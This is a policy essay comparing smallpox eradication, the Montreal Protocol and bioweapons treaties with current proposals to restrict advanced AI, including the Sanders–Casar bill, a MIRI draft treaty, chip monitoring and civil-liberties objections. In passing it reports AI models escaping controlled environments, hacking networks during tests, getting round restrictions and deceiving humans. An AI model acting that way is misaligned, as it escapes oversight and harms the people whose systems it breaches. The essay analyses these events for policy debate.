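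Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because one remaining outbreak could have restarted the disease everywhere. It succeeded under democracies, dictatorships and even governments at war. Cases were easy to find, since almost everyone infected developed a visible rash and no animal carried the disease. Health workers could show people a picture and offer a reward for reporting cases. Every country gained from eradication because it could stop vaccinating, and rich countries could afford to pay for poor ones. No state had to give up a military advantage or trust another with its security.

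The campaign to eradicate smallpox did override some people's rights. In India, workers searched more than 100 million homes for cases, and in the last stages of the campaign in South Asia, some teams vaccinated people by force. India's elected government was able to order intrusive searches for one purpose and stop them when the disease was gone. These searches are among the few real precedents for the kind that might find someone making a virus in a kitchen, though the searchers were looking for sick people whose families usually wanted help.

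The Soviet Union cheated even while cooperating on smallpox eradication. In 1971 a smallpox outbreak in the town of Aralsk infected ten people and killed three. Soviet officials did not report it to the World Health Organization, and a former deputy health minister later said that a weapons test had caused it. According to Alibek, the military went on to stockpile tons of the virus. Eradication made smallpox more valuable as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating their people. The Americans could therefore infer little about Soviet intentions in general from cooperation on smallpox.

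The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every country eventually joined. The treaty barred members from trading these chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, paid their additional costs. Chemical companies had nearly developed substitutes, and some stood to profit from selling them.

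The United States, the largest producer, also had little reason to free ride. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. Acting alone would have cost the same and still brought $1.4 trillion. In the payoff table for A and B, a party that showed restraint lost more than it gained. Here the United States would have gained at least 65 times what it spent, whatever other countries did. Limiting carbon emissions is harder because fossil fuels run most of the economy and much of the benefit goes to other countries.

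Cheating on the protocol also leaves traces in the air that any country can measure. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was producing a banned chemical, CFC-11, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. They did not need a Chinese whistleblower or a foreign inspector to find the violation. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. A laboratory working on a pathogen, by contrast, may release nothing that foreigners can detect until an accident, as at Sverdlovsk.

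Regime type explains little of the difference between these three attempts, since the Soviet Union took part in all of them. Verification and the distribution of burdens explain more. In 1946 the parties would have had to expose their most important secrets and give up a decisive weapon, or the chance of one. For smallpox and ozone, other countries could see most violations, and every major power expected to gain more than it lost. Regime type matters more for a treaty like the 1972 convention, which had no inspectors and so depended on people inside each country to expose violations there.

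### Which cases reach the historical record

Historians can study only the accidents they know about, which can make closed governments look safer than they are. Suppose an open and a closed country each have ten serious accidents. If the open country reveals nine and the closed one three, the closed country will look three times as safe. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* calls Sverdlovsk the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and considers it nearly certain that there have been others. Researchers know as much as they do about the Soviet Union because it fell. If a closed government that is still in power handled a similar accident competently, or hid one completely, they would have nothing to study.

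Writers also tend to choose memorable disasters, such as Chernobyl to show that secrecy kills, or smallpox to show that rivals can cooperate. Such cases can disprove sweeping claims. The Soviet evacuation after Chernobyl disproves the claim that closed governments cannot act fast, and the eradication of smallpox disproves the claim that only a world government can solve a weakest-link problem. But these cases cannot show how often open or closed governments succeed, and because humanity survived all of them, they may make the dangers look more manageable than they are.

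None of these cases involved a weapon that any individual could make. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came closest. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had sent them alone. Investigators had focused on him by tracing the spores to one flask and checking the people with access to it. He killed himself in 2008 before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence by itself did not prove where the spores came from. Investigators had a list of people to check because the weapon required a specialised laboratory and a rare strain, and they would have had no such list if it could have been made in a kitchen.

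## What current proposals to restrict AI would demand of people and states

Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, so few companies can do it. For now, a government that wanted to restrict these systems could begin with those companies, much as the FBI could investigate the anthrax letters by working through a list of the few people with access to the strain. The main proposals all rely on the number of developers being small, but they differ in what they would ban, whom they would punish and how far they would reach beyond those companies.

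### Four sets of rules

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It is not law. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

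According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, reckless violations of the bill could carry up to 20 years in prison for some company decision-makers and for individuals acting without a company. Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets, and the department could order them to disconnect or disable a dangerous system. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

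In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their treaty would ban training AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level in the Sanders bill, and require approval and monitoring for training above 10²². Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect companies and universities but hardly any households. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

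The EU AI Act is already in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, and order companies to change them or withdraw them from the European market. The strictest duties, such as assessing the risk of large-scale harm and reporting serious incidents, apply mainly to companies whose models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies do not need permission to train or release a model. The Act also exempts military uses and much research done before a product reaches the market, so the Commission has less power over a system that a company builds but does not release.

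US export controls are older and restrict foreign access to technology. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends listed chips or technology abroad, and showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

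| | What it forbids | Whom it watches | Penalties | Who can challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill (not law) | Superintelligence, systems with certain warning signs and, for a time, training at or above 10²⁵ operations | Developers, and anyone who has a banned system | Up to 20 years in prison, loss of charter and assets | Defendants before a jury; companies, ordinarily, in federal court |
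| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, large unmonitored groups of chips, some research | Owners and makers of AI chips, and thousands of researchers | Sanctions or stronger measures against states | Governments; individuals through their own national courts |
| EU AI Act | Supplying general-purpose models without meeting safety duties | Companies that supply models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Companies, in the EU's courts |
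| US export controls | Sending listed chips or technology abroad without a licence | Exporters, their customers and foreign staff | Up to 20 years in prison, fines, loss of export rights | Companies, mostly within the Commerce Department |

The last column shows how the measures differ in the ways people can challenge them. EU judges can cancel or reduce a fine. Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for court review, so a company denied a licence appeals mainly to the department that denied it. This makes export controls quick to use and hard to contest. Under the treaty, an Executive Council made up at first of only the United States and China would govern limits that applied to researchers in Brazil or Kenya. An American researcher could challenge the limits before independent judges, but a Chinese researcher would have to rely on courts that answer to the Communist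 Party.

The choice of threshold also affects who is restricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that repeated this training run would break the treaty, but the Sanders bill's pause and the EU's strictest duties would not apply to it.

Two other American bills propose simpler restrictions. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley, would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing before release and would fine those who did not at least $1 million a day. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Officials could enforce that halt by inspecting building sites.

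### Banning systems for what they might become

The Sanders bill goes further than its title suggests because it also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that any one of the six listed traits is enough, and that the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By their description, the bill would outlaw systems already on sale.

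Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes most regulation, but its reading of the bill is hard to fault. In the British government's Zero Energy test, OpenAI's two Astra models broke into a hardened company network in every completed run. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the listed traits include the capacity to deceive humans. Far weaker models can do that. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That may well be his intention, but a prosecutor would apply the bill's text.

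The text also forbids people to possess or fund a banned system. This would make little difference if only five companies had one, but a law written to restrain a few billionaires could also apply to hobbyists and students who have downloaded open-weight models. Anyone who kept a model that could hack or help automate research might be committing a crime, and might be considered reckless if they had read about its abilities.

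Better drafting could remove much of this problem. Congress could ban systems that reach a measured level of ability, such as completing a specified set of research tasks without human help, and exempt people who merely keep a copy of an older model. The definition of superintelligence has already changed once. Sanders and Casar's early summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human performance, whereas the bill they introduced requires a system to exceed it. A court would still have to decide which tasks count towards "most". The result would be very different if it counted only office tasks done on a computer than if it included nursing and plumbing.

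The end of the pause is also uncertain, because it depends on officials rather than a date. A president who wanted to stop AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department empty. One who wanted to help a friendly company could fill them with allies and write rules that favored it. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary, raises this second danger. Its comparison with losses at the Postal Service is weak, as it partly admits, but any president who appointed the department's head would have considerable influence over which companies could build the most powerful technology in the country.

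### Why chokepoints matter

A chokepoint is something that every AI developer needs and few people control, such as advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and a single Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones, using machines that only one Dutch company produces. Large data centres also use a great deal of electricity. Governments can therefore track chips from the factory to the data centre, and inspectors can check what a few hundred sites are doing without entering anyone's home.

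The treaty's limit of 16 chips shows how such a rule can spare small users. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, which is banned. A university department could therefore do a lot of work on its own machines before approaching the ban.

Unlike enriched uranium, chips become more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year, because researchers find better methods. The transformer design behind modern language models alone cut the number by a factor of seven. A fixed threshold therefore protects less over time. After three years of such progress, 10²⁵ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ now. To maintain the same protection, governments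 would have to keep lowering the threshold, bringing more chip owners under the rules each time.

Suppose that building a dangerous system now takes 10,000 chips, and that 100 sites in the world have that many. Suppose also that smaller sites are more common, so that the number of sites with enough chips doubles each time the number needed halves.

| Years from now | Chips needed, halving yearly | Sites covered | Chips needed, falling threefold yearly | Sites covered |
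|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 400 | 1,111 | 900 |
| 4 | 625 | 1,600 | 123 | 8,100 |
| 6 | 156 | 6,400 | 14 | 72,900 |
| 8 | 39 | 25,600 | 1.5 | 656,100 |

If inspectors visit every site once a month and each makes 100 visits a year, 12 inspectors are enough at the start. After eight years, the same work would take about 3,100 inspectors if the number of chips needed halves each year, or about 79,000 if it falls to a third each year, which is not far short of the Stasi's 91,000 employees.

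The kind of place inspectors visit would also change. American courts let inspectors into closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant for each visit, but they protect homes much more strongly. In the faster case, a single chip would be enough after about eight and a half years. Soon after that, a good gaming computer might be enough, and tens of millions of households would come under the rules. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

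This is their main reason for restricting research. If nobody finds better methods, the number of chips needed stays high and home computers stay harmless. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the relevant work, and they would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. In effect, they propose limiting the freedom of a small profession now to avoid having to watch everybody later.

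That bargain depends on research remaining a job for a few experts. Reason cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If a model can do an expert's work, a list of experts no longer covers everyone who could make progress. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments needed to act before developers trained such systems, because controlling how people use a model is more invasive than controlling how companies train one. Some less intrusive options may therefore already be gone.

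Open-weight models also weaken the chokepoint, because a limit on training can stop the next model but not the use of one that thousands of people have already copied. The best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in the British tests of hacking ability. Governments could require safety tests before a company publishes a model's parameters, which would burden a few developers. Once the parameters are public, the remaining choices are to strengthen defences, control the large data centres where people run many copies at once, or search private computers.

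### Revealing only what inspectors need

Inspections can be less intrusive if they reveal only the answer to one question. A sniffer dog at an airport can signal that a bag contains explosives without anyone opening it. Andrew Trask and colleagues called this approach structured transparency in 2020. In a data centre, inspectors need to know whether the chips are training a banned system or running a permitted one. In principle, tamper-resistant chips could keep an encrypted record of their work, and software could use it to determine which, without exposing the company's code or its customers' messages.

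Such a system can also require several people to agree before anyone sees more. Suppose each of five key-holders independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive request. If any three can unlock the records, the chance of abuse is 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single official. If all five must agree, it falls to 0.001 per cent. But suppose each also has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a proper request. Requiring all five would then have a 41 per cent chance of blocking an urgent inspection, compared with 0.9 per cent if only three were required.

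The calculation fails if one person can appoint or dismiss all the key-holders. The American privacy board, down to a single member in 2026, shows how quickly a group of independent overseers can disappear. Keys held by rival governments would be harder to capture, but rivals might refuse proper requests out of spite.

The technology for monitoring chips is not ready. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Even a perfect system could monitor only chips whose location inspectors knew, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for undeclared sites. Nor would the system determine what inspectors are allowed to check for. A later government could use chips that can report banned training runs to find out that someone is running a banned newspaper's website.

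### Speech, property and fair warning

Software developers have a serious free speech argument against some of these rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The claim to protection is strong for a scientific paper on training methods and weaker for a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Running 10,000 chips for three months looks more like operating a factory than speaking.

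The treaty's research ban would therefore be harder to defend in American courts than its limits on chips. The ban resembles the order that stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb, except that it would cover a whole field. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution, so the president could not avoid the problem by signing an agreement with China.

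Others object on property grounds. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 lets the state restrict people's ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mittiga and Lazar apply similar tests to emergency powers. A rule for sites with thousands of chips might pass Montana's test, but a rule for every home computer probably would not. The act does not bind Congress, because federal law overrides state law.

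Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that no technical or legal definition of superintelligence exists, and that governments should punish fraud, hacking and theft under the laws they already have. The complaint about definitions is fair, because people should be able to tell what a criminal law forbids, especially when reckless violations can lead to 20 years in prison. But existing laws mostly act after the harm, which works only if people survive it. Investigators could deal with an incident Raus himself mentions, in which an OpenAI model hacked the company Hugging Face during a test, because everyone survived.

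Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects the aim itself. He thinks superintelligence should be widely distributed, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. This would prevent one company or government from having all the power. But it would also give the technology to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, so his proposal is safe only if defence is easier than attack.

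### How supporters answer

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* with Akash Wasil in 2023, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with colleagues in 2024, would require licences for large training runs and exempt small ones. A ban of this kind would constrain a few very large companies and leave nearly everyone else free to use and write software.

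The chemical weapons treaty is a useful precedent because it lets international inspectors into private factories in democracies. When the United States joined, Congress required officials to get a warrant if an owner refused entry. The precedent is limited, though, because chemical companies gave up very little profitable business, whereas AI companies would have to abandon the product they have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in.

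Some of the AI companies' staff support a ban. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks the technology could turn out very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path. Employees like these know the technology well and have a financial interest in its success, so their support carries some weight, but a handful of signatures cannot show what most of their colleagues think.

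Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. This reply partly conflicts with their view that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey. If that view is right, everyone would more likely lose control, including those few people, and the case against racing would rest mainly on the risk of extinction. The comparison with tyranny is more persuasive to readers who think the technical problem can be solved.

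### Acting alone and acting with China

The Sanders bill would bind only the United States at first, although it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, is open to a pause of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Casar answers that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

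A six-month pause could still be useful if negotiators used the time. It would also show China that the United States was willing to make a sacrifice. In the models of AI races, however, the side that falls behind has the most to gain by cutting corners on safety, so a pause that only let China catch up might make the next stage more dangerous.

In its public statements, China supports cooperation on AI safety in general terms. At Britain's 2023 AI summit, it signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and published a plan that stressed national sovereignty and access to the technology for poorer countries. None of these statements includes a proposal to cap training or an offer to let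 foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

China already requires companies to register public chatbots and put them through security reviews, which cover political content as well as safety. It could probably impose a limit on its own companies faster than the United States could, but that would reassure Americans only if they could check it. The MIRI treaty would therefore let each country gather its own evidence. Both would also accept limits together, whereas the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have let the United States keep its bombs until controls were working. But the United States would give up a lead, and China would have to expose sites that it may regard as military secrets.

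Donald Trump has shown little interest in such a deal. In the week of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said whoever wins superintelligence wins. Roll Call reports that Sanders urged him to negotiate a ban with Xi, while Representative Ro Khanna asked only for basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants a verifiable agreement with China but declined to endorse the Sanders bill, saying a more measured approach was necessary.

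### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Voters also backed restrictions in most local ballot measures on data centres, but Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that those campaigns were mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Voters who reject a data centre because of its electricity use may have no opinion on superintelligence, and the company can build elsewhere.

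The Sanders bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Trump, who prefers voluntary measures, could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that he signed an order in June creating a process for developers to voluntarily share models with the government before release. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up other AI bills after AI agents escaped from controlled environments.

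These obstacles are ordinary features of divided power. They have prevented Congress from quickly passing a badly drafted criminal law and have also left the United States without binding federal safety rules for its most powerful AI systems. An authoritarian president who shared Trump's opinions would not have acted any sooner.

Casar now wants to start with what he calls a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and he hopes some Republicans will support it. The narrower aim would avoid most of the disputes about what counts as superintelligence. Enforcing the bill could still be intrusive for AI companies, because their engineers already use AI to write code every day. To tell permitted help from forbidden self-improvement, inspectors would need to see how much of the research AI was doing and how much people still directed.
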